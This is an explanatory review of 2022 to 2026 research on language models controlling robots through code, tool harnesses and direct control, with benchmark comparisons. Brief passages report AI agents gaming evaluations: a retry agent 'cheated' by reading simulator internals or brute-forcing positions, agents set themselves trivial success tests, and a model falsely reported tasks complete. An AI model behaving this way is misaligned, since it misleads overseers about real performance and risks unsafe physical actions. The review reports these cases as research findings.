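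A model can also reach the first two levels through a program. Liang and colleagues had Codex write a short controller that set the joint torques of a simulated arm. The controller worked, but it didn't account for gravity, and Codex needed hints about which type of controller to write. In 2023 Huang and colleagues called it impractical for language models to output control commands directly rather than through a program. By October 2026, Williams was reporting that GPT-6 Astra could specify exact gripper positions itself, though it paused for seconds between movements.

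### How much did the primitives contribute?

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies physical grounding as the main difficulty in controlling robots with code. A program consists of exact symbols, but a robot's movements are continuous and somewhat unpredictable, and they depend on its shape, its calibration and what it touches. When `put_first_on_second` works, it is partly because of Codex and partly because engineers chose a suction cup and programmed it to stop on contact.

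The choice of language model affected how often the robot succeeded. When Ahn and colleagues kept SayCan's skills the same and replaced PaLM with an older Google model, FLAN, the robot completed 61% of the instructions in the mock kitchen instead of 74%. PaLM was larger and had different training data, so the comparison can't show whether training on code was responsible. It also didn't test how either model would have performed without the skills.

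Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their programs could do only what the available primitives allowed. They also expected Codex to have trouble with a request such as building a house from the blocks, because none of its examples involved a complex three-dimensional structure. Measuring how much of the work a model can do itself requires keeping the tasks the same and removing the ready-made functions, as Fu and colleagues later did in CaP-X.

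## What happened when coding agents were asked to program robots?

In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues gave twelve language models the same tasks while varying the functions the models could call. The full collection contains 187 simulated tasks, from which they chose seven for the detailed comparison: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. They ran 100 trials of each task in each condition.

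### Removing the ready-made functions

In the easiest condition, a model could call high-level primitives, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. Fu and colleagues then made the job harder in three steps. First they withheld the exact positions, so vision software had to find the objects in camera images. Next they replaced the high-level primitives with the low-level ones they were built from and included examples of their use. Finally they removed the examples and left only a short description of each function. In all these conditions, the model wrote one program and could run it only once.

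The models' average success rate fell at every step. In the hardest condition, the best models completed a little over 30% of trials, compared with 88.5% for the experts' programs. Crashes explain only part of the decline, because some programs ran without errors and still failed at the physical task. The engineers who write high-level primitives evidently deserve much of the credit that observers might give to the model.

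The comparison with experts puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts debugged their programs until they worked well, while each model had to get its program right without seeing what the robot did. An experienced programmer would also do worse under the same restriction.

High-level primitives also restrict what a program can do. When the models had only low-level primitives, some wrote programs that tried another way of finding an object if the first one failed. A fixed command for picking things up doesn't allow this. For this reason, Fu and colleagues recommend judging coding agents mainly on low-level primitives.

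### Feedback in words and in pictures

The researchers then let the models try again within a trial. After each program ran, the model received its printed output and any error messages, and could write another program. The researchers did not reset the scene between programs, so if the first program knocked a cube over, the next one started with the cube knocked over.

This feedback helped most of the models. The successful ones used it by adding print statements to show where the vision software had located each object, or by comparing the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other. Programmers use similar checks when they can't see inside a running program.

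Adding a camera image after each turn produced worse results than text feedback alone. Fu and colleagues also had a separate vision-language model describe the scene in words at the start, then report after each turn what had changed and whether the task was complete. The coding models did better with these descriptions than with either error messages alone or raw images, so the images did contain useful information.

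Fu and colleagues suspect that developers rarely train models on code together with pictures of its physical results. If so, a model can be good at programming and reasonably good at vision but still unable to use what it sees to correct its program. That would be a serious problem for the claim that coding ability carries over to robotics, because a robot's mistakes often show up in an image but not in the error log. However, the models tested were from early 2026 or earlier, and computer vision has improved a lot since.

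Feedback could also make up for missing high-level functions. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the test, was given low-level functions, usage examples and feedback in words, and could inspect and revise its work. It did better than it had with high-level functions and a single attempt, and about as well as it had with high-level functions and the same feedback.

### An agent with its own library

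Fu and colleagues combined these lessons in a harness called CaP-Agent0, which uses existing models without further training. It has three parts:

- A vision-language model describes the scene and any changes in words.
- A library holds nine general functions that recurred in the models' earlier successful programs, so the agent doesn't have to write them again.
- At each turn, the harness requests nine candidate programs, either from one model or from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model call combines the candidates into the program that runs.

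Using only low-level primitives, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks. This is an impressive improvement from 30%, but the experts' programs ran once, while the agent could look at the result and try again. The library's functions, though general-purpose, also came from successful programs for the same seven tasks.

The researchers tested the agent on a broader set of 30 simulated tasks, in which they swapped objects around or changed the instruction. Its average success rate was between 12% and 26%, depending on the group of tasks and the type of change. That was competitive with the VLA models they tested, but far from expert reliability.

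CaP-Agent0 did better with a simulated humanoid on wheels that had to find an object in a room, drive to it and pick it up. It collected a radio in 14 of 25 trials, compared with 9 for the experts' program, and a drinks can in 18, the same as the experts' program. The experts' program often drove so close to the radio that it was no longer in the camera's view. CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view, and when it knocked the can over, it calculated a new grip. With only 25 trials, its lead on the radio could be luck, but an agent that checks its work should make adjustments like these.

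The researchers also ran CaP-Agent0 on two real robots. In one demonstration it searched under a row of cups for a hidden object, and in another it read a sum and picked out the blocks that gave the answer.

### Starting again after every failure

Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, gave an agent much more freedom to retry after failing. They connected Claude Opus 4.5 to three robot simulators through the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's harness for software agents, which they did not modify for robotics. The agent read the simulator's documentation, wrote a script of gripper movements and ran it. If the script failed, the agent revised and reran it until it succeeded or concluded that more attempts were unlikely to help.

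The agent solved 84.9% of 120 tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs for a robot arm. It also succeeded in 60 of 70 trials in ManiSkill3, a simulator that varied the objects' positions, and in 48 of 50 tasks in MetaWorld, a simulator with a different arm.

Fu and colleagues had tested the same Claude model along with the others, and none had averaged much over 30% in their hardest condition. Tsui and colleagues used different tasks, but two other changes must have helped. Their simulators gave the agent the exact position of every object, and the agent could start over any number of times. When they limited it to ten attempts per task, it solved 70.6% of the LIBERO tasks. When they then removed the limit for the 35 tasks it had failed, it solved 17 of them.

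The agent's work closely resembled debugging. In one task, it had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet, but the gripper closed without lifting the bowl. The agent worked out from the recorded coordinates that the gripper was pushing the bowl away as it approached. It wrote a short script to compare the positions of the fingertips and the bowl's rim, then changed the movement so that the gripper came straight down. The agent succeeded on the fifth attempt.

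This is good evidence that a debugging cycle developed for software can improve a robot program, but weaker evidence about real robots, where nobody can supply exact coordinates. Tsui and colleagues point out that if a camera consistently misjudged the bowl's position, the agent might keep making the same wrong correction.

The agent failed all five trials of inserting a peg, which was among the most precise work, even though it understood the goal and had perfect information about where everything was. Tsui and colleagues blame the agent's speed, because its reasoning takes seconds and the adjustments must happen in milliseconds. They suggest that a VLA model may suit such tasks better. Agents can also avoid this problem by training a policy. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a system that lets coding agents reset a real scene, run a policy, check the outcome and improve the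 policy. The resulting policies reached 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins.

The researchers also tested whether human advice would help, with tips such as keeping the gripper high while moving it. The tips raised the LIBERO score to 88.2%, and the agent solved every MetaWorld task when it had them. On ManiSkill3, successes fell from 60 to 57 with the tips. Tsui and colleagues conclude that unsuitable advice can do harm, but a difference of three trials is too small to establish that.

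An agent that can retry without limit may also find solutions that its designers didn't want. Tsui and colleagues used Claude Code to review the successful scripts for signs of cheating, and then rejected two MetaWorld solutions. One read the simulator's internal data. The other searched through every possible final position, which could cause hundreds of collisions on a real robot. The researchers did not check a sample of the scripts that passed the review, so they may have missed other cases of cheating.

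### Practice at programming a robot

None of these tests changed the models, but Fu and colleagues also trained one, a 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote a robot program, the simulator ran it, and the reward depended on whether the robot completed the task. During training, the researchers supplied high-level primitives and exact object positions so that a good program wouldn't lose its reward because of a vision error. They then tested the model with imperfect vision, running 100 trials per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot.

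| Task | Before training | After training | Experts' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wiping up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lifting a cube, real robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stacking cubes, real robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The gains carried over to the real robot because the model had learned which functions to call and how to combine them, rather than movements, and the real robot offered the same functions. The model scored much higher at stacking on the real robot than in simulation. The experts' program also did better on the real robot, so the real set-up was probably easier.

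These results count somewhat against the idea that training on code is enough. The Qwen model already specialised in coding, yet it almost never stacked two cubes successfully until it practised the robot tasks and was rewarded for the physical outcome. But the model was small, and Fu and colleagues tested it on the same three tasks they trained it on, so the experiment can't show whether this practice would help with other tasks.

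### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

The researchers in these experiments had already connected the agent to its robot or simulator, but in Project Fetch, making that connection was part of the test. In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues recruited eight Anthropic employees with little experience of robots and randomly divided them into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other could use only the internet. Each team had one day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own control program, and finally with a program that worked without a human driver.

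The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect, and some of the information online is wrong. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim and abandoned the easiest method. After the team had struggled for a long time, the organisers gave them a hint. The team without Claude got the laser sensor working only near the end of the day.

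Claude did not speed up everything. The team without Claude was quicker to write a program for driving the robot and to plot the robot's position, although its driving program showed only occasional still images, while the Claude team's had live video. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Its position tracker was almost finished but had flipped coordinates, and the team spent time on a different approach instead of fixing the error. It also made a mistake that could have hurt someone when it told its robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds with the other team's table less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot.

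By the end of the day, the robot with the Claude-assisted program could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

For the second phase, published in June 2026, Ilie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks and ran three trials. The table covers the four tasks that both human teams finished, and shows the total code each group wrote.

| | People without Claude | People with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
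|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Some of the speed is unsurprising, because a language model writes code faster than a person and doesn't have to coordinate with three colleagues. The change in what Claude could do alone is more informative. In less than a year, it went from being unable to connect to the robot to completing every step before the fetching, often with code that worked the first time. It made one poor choice, an outdated method for detecting objects, but got it to work.

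Even so, the experiment involved only two teams, one robot and three trials of the newer model. The volunteers used Claude every day at work. Everyone on the team without it found it strange to work that way, and some said their coding skills felt less sharp than before. A team that had never relied on AI might have been less disoriented, which would have narrowed the gap between the teams.

The successes and failures fit a narrow version of the programming claim. Finding the right driver, reading a sensor and writing a control program are software problems, and a good coding agent solved them on hardware it had to work out for itself. The robot's own software handled walking. But returning the ball required detecting that it had drifted, relating the drift to the last push and adjusting the next one. People managed this with the hand controller after some practice. A researcher with more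 robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and a better harness, though they have not shown it. Anthropic's wider robotics tests examine this weakness in controlling movement more directly.

### From one success to a repeatable job

A factory robot has to repeat a job for months while the objects vary, so a script that works once is of limited use. Writing a program that handles the variation is a harder test. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, had agents write one reusable program for each of 28 simulated environments, where the number, shape and arrangement of the objects could change. They supplied complete information about the objects and left vision out. *Embodied First Exam* reports that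 agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have written planning programs that work on problems they had not seen.

*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is aimed more directly at industrial work and shares several authors with CaP-X, including Ken Goldberg. It describes two problems with having one agent write free-form code for a long task. The agent loses track of its constraints as the conversation grows, and it sometimes invents functions that don't exist or sets itself a trivial test of success. In the paper's system, Graph-as-Policy (GaP), agents build a graph, a kind of flowchart in which each box performs one operation and the arrows carry results to the next.

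For a job such as making popcorn, one agent first divides the work into stages, such as turning the stove's knob and picking up the pan. Other agents build a small graph for each stage from a library of 51 skills, which cover vision, grip planning, movement and checking. Software then rejects any graph with a missing or mismatched input. The system runs the job repeatedly in simulation, with the objects in many positions. After each round, the agents look for the causes of failure and edit the graph. The system tests each edit on 100 new arrangements and discards it if it lowers the success rate or slows the robot down. The finished graph runs on the robot without the agents.

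The first popcorn graph succeeded in 33% of simulated trials. The simulator's records showed that the gripper wasn't touching the pan, so the agents changed the method for choosing a grip. They then set the vision software to detect the handle instead of the whole pan, and finally adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After these changes, the graph succeeded in 94% of simulated trials and in 18 of 20 trials on a real arm. Other graphs placed a requested grocery item in a basket in all 25 real trials and packed 28 of 30 items.

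Without this structure, the success rate on the grocery tasks was zero, both when Chen and colleagues asked a single model for an ordinary Python program and when they asked it to build the whole graph. But they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, and a stronger one might need less help. *TAMPAgent* (2026), which moved GaP to a mobile robot and had Codex agents build the graphs, gives a hint of this. In the episodes its researchers inspected, the main agent had one generic graph built, which looked at the scene, performed whatever action the agent named and looked again. The agent ran that graph up to 179 times in an episode, so the plan stayed in its conversation and the graph contributed little. However, that robot was not repeating a fixed job, so it had less use for a permanent program.

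GaP also had advantages that a household robot would lack. Chen and colleagues assume that the work area is fixed, and that the shapes of all the objects and the range of their positions are known in advance. The skills in the library matter too. To plug in a USB-C cable, the graph called four functions, which aligned the cable, touched the port, inserted the plug and pulled it out. The insertion function tried a series of points within a square centimetre and measured the force and depth at each one. Using these measurements, the robot succeeded in 121 of 130 insertions. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at this kind of precise task in simulation. The programming approach can therefore handle some tight fits if the agent has a function that reacts to contact while the robot is moving.

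Even with a 93% success rate, failures add up when the robot has to do several insertions in a row. When it had to fill all seven ports in order, it completed the sequence in 6 of 10 attempts, about what one would expect if each insertion had a 7% chance of failing.

For a simulated job that required two arms to lift and flip crates, Chen and colleagues compared GaP's graph with one that an expert had built by hand. GaP's succeeded in 143 of 150 trials and the expert's in 148, at almost the same speed. This is probably the fairest comparison with a human engineer in these studies, because both graphs were finished and ran without further help. Five extra failures in 150 would still matter to a factory. GaP was also slow at the grocery task, completing about 124 simulated orders an hour even after it had practised working faster. Chen and colleagues put the industry standard at 500.

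The Berkeley and NVIDIA researchers presented newer results at a robotics conference in November 2026. According to WATTBA's *Onderzoekers testen robotcode met AI-agents in simulaties* (2026), they gave OpenAI's Astra model access to simulation software and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. Within an hour the model had built a simulation that reproduced the video, including how the sponge deformed. It used the simulation and GaP to write and refine a control program, which then worked on a real robot. In another attempt the robot knocked the rod over because the program used a wrong estimate of the rod's weight, and the researchers gave the model a video of the failure so it could correct the simulation and the program. This goes well beyond the original version of GaP, which needed people to supply the objects' shapes, but it is a single demonstration with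 no reported success rate.

Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, now uses the method commercially, with agents improving robots that people had already built and programmed. 张 (2026), in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, reports that the company used it to analyse sorting data and update its robots' behaviour, and has installed the update on about 30% of its US fleet. Each updated robot sorts more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, according to the University of California, Berkeley. That is about 30 hours of extra work at the industry rate of 500 items an hour.

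## How much does success depend on the way the model is connected to the robot?

In the experiments above, the language model wrote a program or built a graph for the robot to run. In *Claude plays robotics*, published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues gave the same models several ways to control the same robots. They tested twelve models from five companies, half of them versions of Claude, on simple control problems, a simulated four-legged robot, a simulated humanoid and a simulated arm. To keep the comparison fair, they wrote one prompt for each interface, used it for every model, and switched off the Claude models' built-in tools. Most settings had 35 trials per model, and the main arm tests had 200.

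The model had four interfaces to the robot. It could control the robot directly, write a Python function that the computer called at every step to turn sensor readings into an action, train a policy by reinforcement learning, or supervise a policy that someone else had trained.

### Standing and balancing

Two of the simple problems, balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, are so common in textbooks and public code that the models had probably seen solutions in training. So the researchers invented a third, a pinball-like game that awards points for keeping the ball in the air. The best approach is a series of small, controlled bounces rather than hard hits. All the models did poorly at this game under direct control. Newer Claude models were much better than older ones at writing controllers for these problems.

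Across the three problems, nearly every model did worse when it trained a policy than when it wrote a controller. Training a policy requires a model to get the environment, the reward and the schedule right together, and each mistake takes longer to discover. GPT-5.4 was an exception at pinball, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

The advantage of writing code was clearest on the four-legged robot. Python controllers written by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote controllers that were about as good, but the two models fell far behind when they had to set the motor forces directly. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 could balance the robot but could not make it stand up.

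Consistency is a likely reason for this difference. A controller applies the same formula to every sensor reading, while a model controlling the robot directly has to produce a dozen new numbers at each step, and a small error soon tips the robot over. The models' slowness can't be the reason, because the simulator paused while they were thinking. This result is the strongest case for the programming claim, because GPT-5.4 could write a program to do something it could not do itself.

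But the controllers were fragile. Only a few models balanced the robot well on the first attempt, and the researchers reset the scene before each new attempt. When they varied the starting position so that the robot sometimes began on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. The humanoid was even harder to control. Newer models were somewhat better at keeping it upright, but no model ever got it up from the floor.

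On the pendulum and pinball problems, the newer models' first attempts were generally no better than the older models'. The newer models did better than the older ones on later attempts, by changing their approach after a failure. Supporters of the training claim expected debugging to teach this habit, but these tests can't show where the models acquired it.

### Telling the model where things are

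For these tests, Berman and colleagues left the simulator running while the models generated their responses, because a robot arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over. After each movement, the model received a new image and readings from the gripper's force sensors. The tasks were kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 trials, and several models completed none.

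The researchers then tried giving the models more visual information. Neither coloring the image by distance nor labeling the outline of each object made much difference. A cursor helped every model. The model could move this small red X around the image from the gripper's camera to get the name of the object at that point and the distance to it. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 trials).

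When a ready-made policy handled the four-legged robot's walking, a similar aid, a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees, improved every model's results. A camera view from behind the robot helped only the two newest Claude models. Extra time to think made little difference to most of the Claude models, and Opus 4.6's score on the navigation tasks varied by less than three points out of 100 between settings. The models seem to have lacked exact measurements more than reasoning.

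Visual aids could even mislead the model. In a test with a real robot dog, the researchers drew a crosshair in the middle of the camera image. Opus 4.6 used it to straighten the robot's path along a corridor. But when the model detected a small bin to the left of the crosshair, it concluded that the way was clear, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Harness K1*, built a harness around measurement. The model calls one tool at a time instead of writing a program. The tools find an object, measure the position of a point or suggest a grip. The harness draws the result on the camera image, and the model chooses the next movement itself. The harness also tracks the measured points as the arm and camera move.

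They compared this harness with one that supplied only ordinary images, using the same 60 simulated cases from LIBERO-PRO. This is a version of the LIBERO household tasks in which the objects have moved or the task has changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 16.7% of cases with only ordinary images and 71.7% with this harness, which was better than GPT-6 Astra's 63.3% with only ordinary images. Astra's success rate rose to 93.3% with this harness.

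Gemini's failures with images alone were mostly spatial. In one trial, it named the correct bowl and plate but then moved the gripper back and forth across 14 centimetres in six consecutive steps while trying to centre the gripper over the bowl. In a third of its failed trials, it wrongly reported that the task was finished. Measurement tools didn't prevent every failure. In one failed trial with the tools, the model had a measurement showing that the gripper was 6.7 centimetres out of line, but it kept making the same small corrections until time ran out.

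Li and colleagues separated the effect of the interface from that of the model more cleanly in another experiment. They trained copies of one small Qwen model on the same 107 successful trials, but with different inputs and outputs. On familiar tasks with new starting positions, the copy that learned to use the measuring tools succeeded 44.2% of the time. The copy that saw only images and wrote its movements as text succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the copy trained like a VLA model never succeeded.

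The tools also helped on a real arm, where Gemini completed eight of nine trials with them and one of nine without. This is evidence that the method can work on real hardware, but it doesn't show how reliable the method is, because there were so few trials and one of them involved some outside guidance.

Camera position can matter as much as the software. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint report from the Chinese company SenseTime and other teams, describes attempts to put a flower in a vase. On a one-armed robot, the gripper held the stem from above, so its camera could not show the mouth of the vase, and Astra dropped the flower beside it. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then put the flower in. People who steer robots to record demonstrations usually watch the scene directly, so a policy trained on those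 recordings has few examples of moving a camera to get a better view.

### Supervising a VLA model

A language model can also leave most of the movement to a VLA model and step in when something goes wrong. Berman and colleagues tested this with MolmoAct, a VLA model, on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct alone.

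Mythos Preview was the strongest model but not the best supervisor. It overrode MolmoAct more often than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did, and it failed trials that MolmoAct would have completed without interference.

The researchers then wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, so a good supervisor had to stop accepting its proposals. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted them about as often as before, which suggests that they had never been judging the proposals. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, though they often failed to find a better movement. Only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the new tasks. Each model had just 36 trials, but the pattern makes sense because a supervisor can add little when the policy already works and much more when it is failing.

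The SenseTime report tested Astra in the second kind of situation. The VLA model was π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Even after extra training for RoboDojo, a difficult simulated benchmark, π0.5 succeeded less than 7% of the time. The table gives the average success rate for several ways of using Astra, π0.5 or both.

| Who controlled the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
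| Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out | 5.8% |
| Astra alone, choosing joint angles | 9.7% |
| Astra alone, choosing one gripper position at a time | 15.6% |
| Astra alone, choosing one to four gripper positions at a time | 20.0% |
| Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |

Astra's planning added nothing when π0.5 had to carry out the plan unaided. The same problem had appeared with SayCan in 2022. Having Astra review the movements worked much better, because it could correct a bad one before the robot made it. Astra's results when working alone also varied by a factor of two, depending on the form of its commands. Joint angles gave the worst results, probably because a model can more easily work out a position in space from an image.

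*Embo-Harness* (2026) reached the same conclusion about reviewing. Its best results came when a VLA model proposed every action and a general-purpose model refined it. Letting the general-purpose model decide when to hand control to the VLA model saved time but lowered the success rate, because it handed over most steps even when the VLA model was unreliable.

Handing over control worked better in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026). In 510 simulated trials, Astra could move a two-armed robot itself or temporarily hand control to a trained policy. Astra alone succeeded 46.7% of the time. The policy π0.5 succeeded 41.4% of the time alone and 53.0% when combined with Astra. InternW0-Δ, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, succeeded 49.2% of the time alone and 56.0% with Astra. Both policies were about as good as Astra in these tests, which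 may be why handing over control did less harm.

Even so, on many tasks the combination did worse than the better of its two parts would have done alone. Yao and colleagues identify three causes:

- Astra called the policy for most steps, even on tasks where that policy rarely succeeded.
- The policy kept following the original instruction for the whole task, because Astra had no way to give it a smaller goal.
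- When Astra took back control, it often failed to keep the gripper closed, and the robot dropped the object.

An engineer could fix the second problem by changing the harness, but the first is a matter of judgement. Other researchers encountered it too. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra's help sometimes caused failures on tasks that a policy could complete alone.

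### Calling ready-made skills

Berman and colleagues connected the models to a walking policy on the simulated four-legged robot. The policy handled balance, so the models only had to choose a speed and a direction, using images from a forward-facing camera. On eleven navigation tasks, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40.

When the models didn't have to control the robot's walking, their main weakness was keeping track of where it was. In one task, they received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to plan the whole route in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs. With the real robot dog, every model failed to complete a loop of the office corridors, often because it missed a turn or acted as if the robot had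 already turned.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, supplied the missing memory. Their system, from Stanford and Caltech, connects Astra to a Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that no model could get off the floor in Anthropic's simulations. Astra calls five skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking an object out of a drawer. It doesn't control the joints, and it calls the skills without a VLA model in between.

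Before starting work, the robot explores the room while Astra chooses where it looks. The system saves images and laser scans, and Astra uses them to build a simulated copy of the room. In one demonstration, a person asked for medicine that was out of sight. Astra used the saved images to work out which drawer it was in, and the robot fetched it. In another, the robot gathered coffee bags on a kitchen island and threw away the cartons that had gone off.

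HomeBody needed no training for that kitchen, and each skill returns whether it worked, so Astra can change its plan. But the demonstrations don't include success rates, and the video of the robot taking an object out of a drawer runs at 4 to 14 times normal speed. The humanoid's progress since July also came partly from the skills. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* found that Astra could do useful work with a humanoid by using trained whole-body controllers, but some lower-level control of its walking remained unreliable.

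### When writing a program is the weaker choice

In July, code was clearly better than direct control for balancing a robot, and direct control of an arm hardly worked. Direct control of arms became a serious option after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra, choosing every movement itself, ranked above all 40 public policies on RoboDojo. Researchers could then ask whether a model that can control a robot directly should still write a program to do it.

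*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) made that comparison on a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells data to AI developers. The robot's basic controller, which accepted gripper positions or speeds and supplied images and depth readings, stayed the same throughout. In one approach, Astra wrote a conventional program that found the objects, built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned a path. In another, Astra used the camera images to choose the movements itself.

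Each test had 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, the robot had to put a single object into a single container, and Astra's program succeeded in 60% of the scenes. In the harder test, the robot had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two. The program succeeded in only 6 scenes (30%), while Astra succeeded in 18 (90%) when it chose the movements itself. That difference is too large to be due to luck.

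The program was good at identifying the object named in the instruction. It failed at gripping, and almost always failed with unusual shapes such as clamps, because a program's author has to anticipate every case. A model that looks at the scene between movements can respond to unexpected cases.

In a third approach, Astra selected ready-made motions from text descriptions. This worked worst, succeeding in only 25% of the easier scenes. HomeBody also uses ready-made skills, but it lets Astra pick its target in the camera image and find out afterwards what happened. A short list of commands may be enough only if the model has this information.

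Toropov's result comes from one company, one robot and one program. It also compares a finished program with a model that could react as it went along. An agent that could watch its program fail and rewrite it, as CaP-Agent0 does, might have closed some of the gap. The program also had the advantage of being quick to build. One engineer working with Astra built it in a couple of evenings, a job that Toropov says once took several engineers months.

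Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with CaP-Agent0. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks for CaP-Agent0 and for Gemini 3.7 Flash when it chose its own movements using the measuring tools.

| Task | CaP-Agent0 (programs) | Gemini with measuring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and stacking cubes | 49% | 100% |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg | 0% | 60% |
| Lifting an object with two arms | 10% | 75% |
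| Wiping up a spill | 100% | 65% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 24% | 5% |

The two systems used different language models, and the CaP-Agent0 figures come from earlier work, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to programming. Still, neither method seems better at everything. Wiping needs the same regular motion over a whole area, which is easy to write as a loop but tedious to choose one stroke at a time. Fitting a nut onto a peg depends on small corrections that are hard to specify beforehand.

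Models can clearly operate robots by writing programs, but these results weaken the stronger claim that programming is the main way for language models to do physical work. By late 2026, for slow jobs in unfamiliar scenes, a model could control an arm better by looking at the scene again after each movement than by writing a program. Balance needs dozens of corrections a second, so it still required a program or a trained policy.

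A model can also combine the two interfaces by writing code while it controls a robot directly. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports, second-hand, that Astra's success rate was 66.3% under direct control and 74.8% with support from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) treats Astra as a coding agent from the start. In its experiments, a description of the robot's body and a set of reusable programs helped Astra finish tasks faster.

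In the SenseTime report, Astra prepared for each task by studying recorded demonstrations and writing a package of notes, images and short Python programs. Some programs calculated joint angles, and others found a suitable movement in the recordings and adapted it to the new scene. With these packages, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 29.7% when it worked alone, and reached 54.2% when it also reviewed π0.5's proposals. The researchers did not test the parts of the package separately, so the gain could have come more from the demonstrations than from the code.

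## Have general-purpose models overtaken models built for robots?

In July 2026, language models could barely control a simulated robot arm directly. Two months later GPT-6 Astra, a model with no publicly known robot training, ranked first on a benchmark designed for specialised robot models. General-purpose models have since led other comparisons, mostly in simulation. Their lead is largest when a robot must interpret an unfamiliar request, and it tends to disappear when the job needs precision or quick reactions.

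### First place on RoboDojo

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* evaluates Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Astra attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts, and the paper compares its results with those of 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of each gripper, then output a new position for one or both grippers.

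Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best specialised policy. Other general-purpose models using the same software succeeded far less often, with 0.9% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for DeepSeek-Flash, so Astra's result is weak evidence about language models as a class. The table gives success rates for RoboDojo's five groups of tasks and includes GalaxeaVLA, the second-ranked specialist.

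| Group of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

Astra ranks first because of its results on the open-ended group of tasks. RoboDojo has no demonstrations for those tasks, as *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out, so the specialists had nothing closely matched to train on. Across the other four groups, DM0.5 averages 23.7% and Astra 20.4%.

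Results on individual tasks differ even more. Astra solved an equation by arranging objects in 40% of its attempts and ordered numbers to make the largest possible number in 60%, while no specialist exceeded 5% on either task. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialist, and it never inserted tubes in a rack or completed a game of tic-tac-toe. When the task was to match a tile played by an opponent, Astra could pick out the right tile but failed all 50 attempts, while GalaxeaVLA succeeded 90% of the time.

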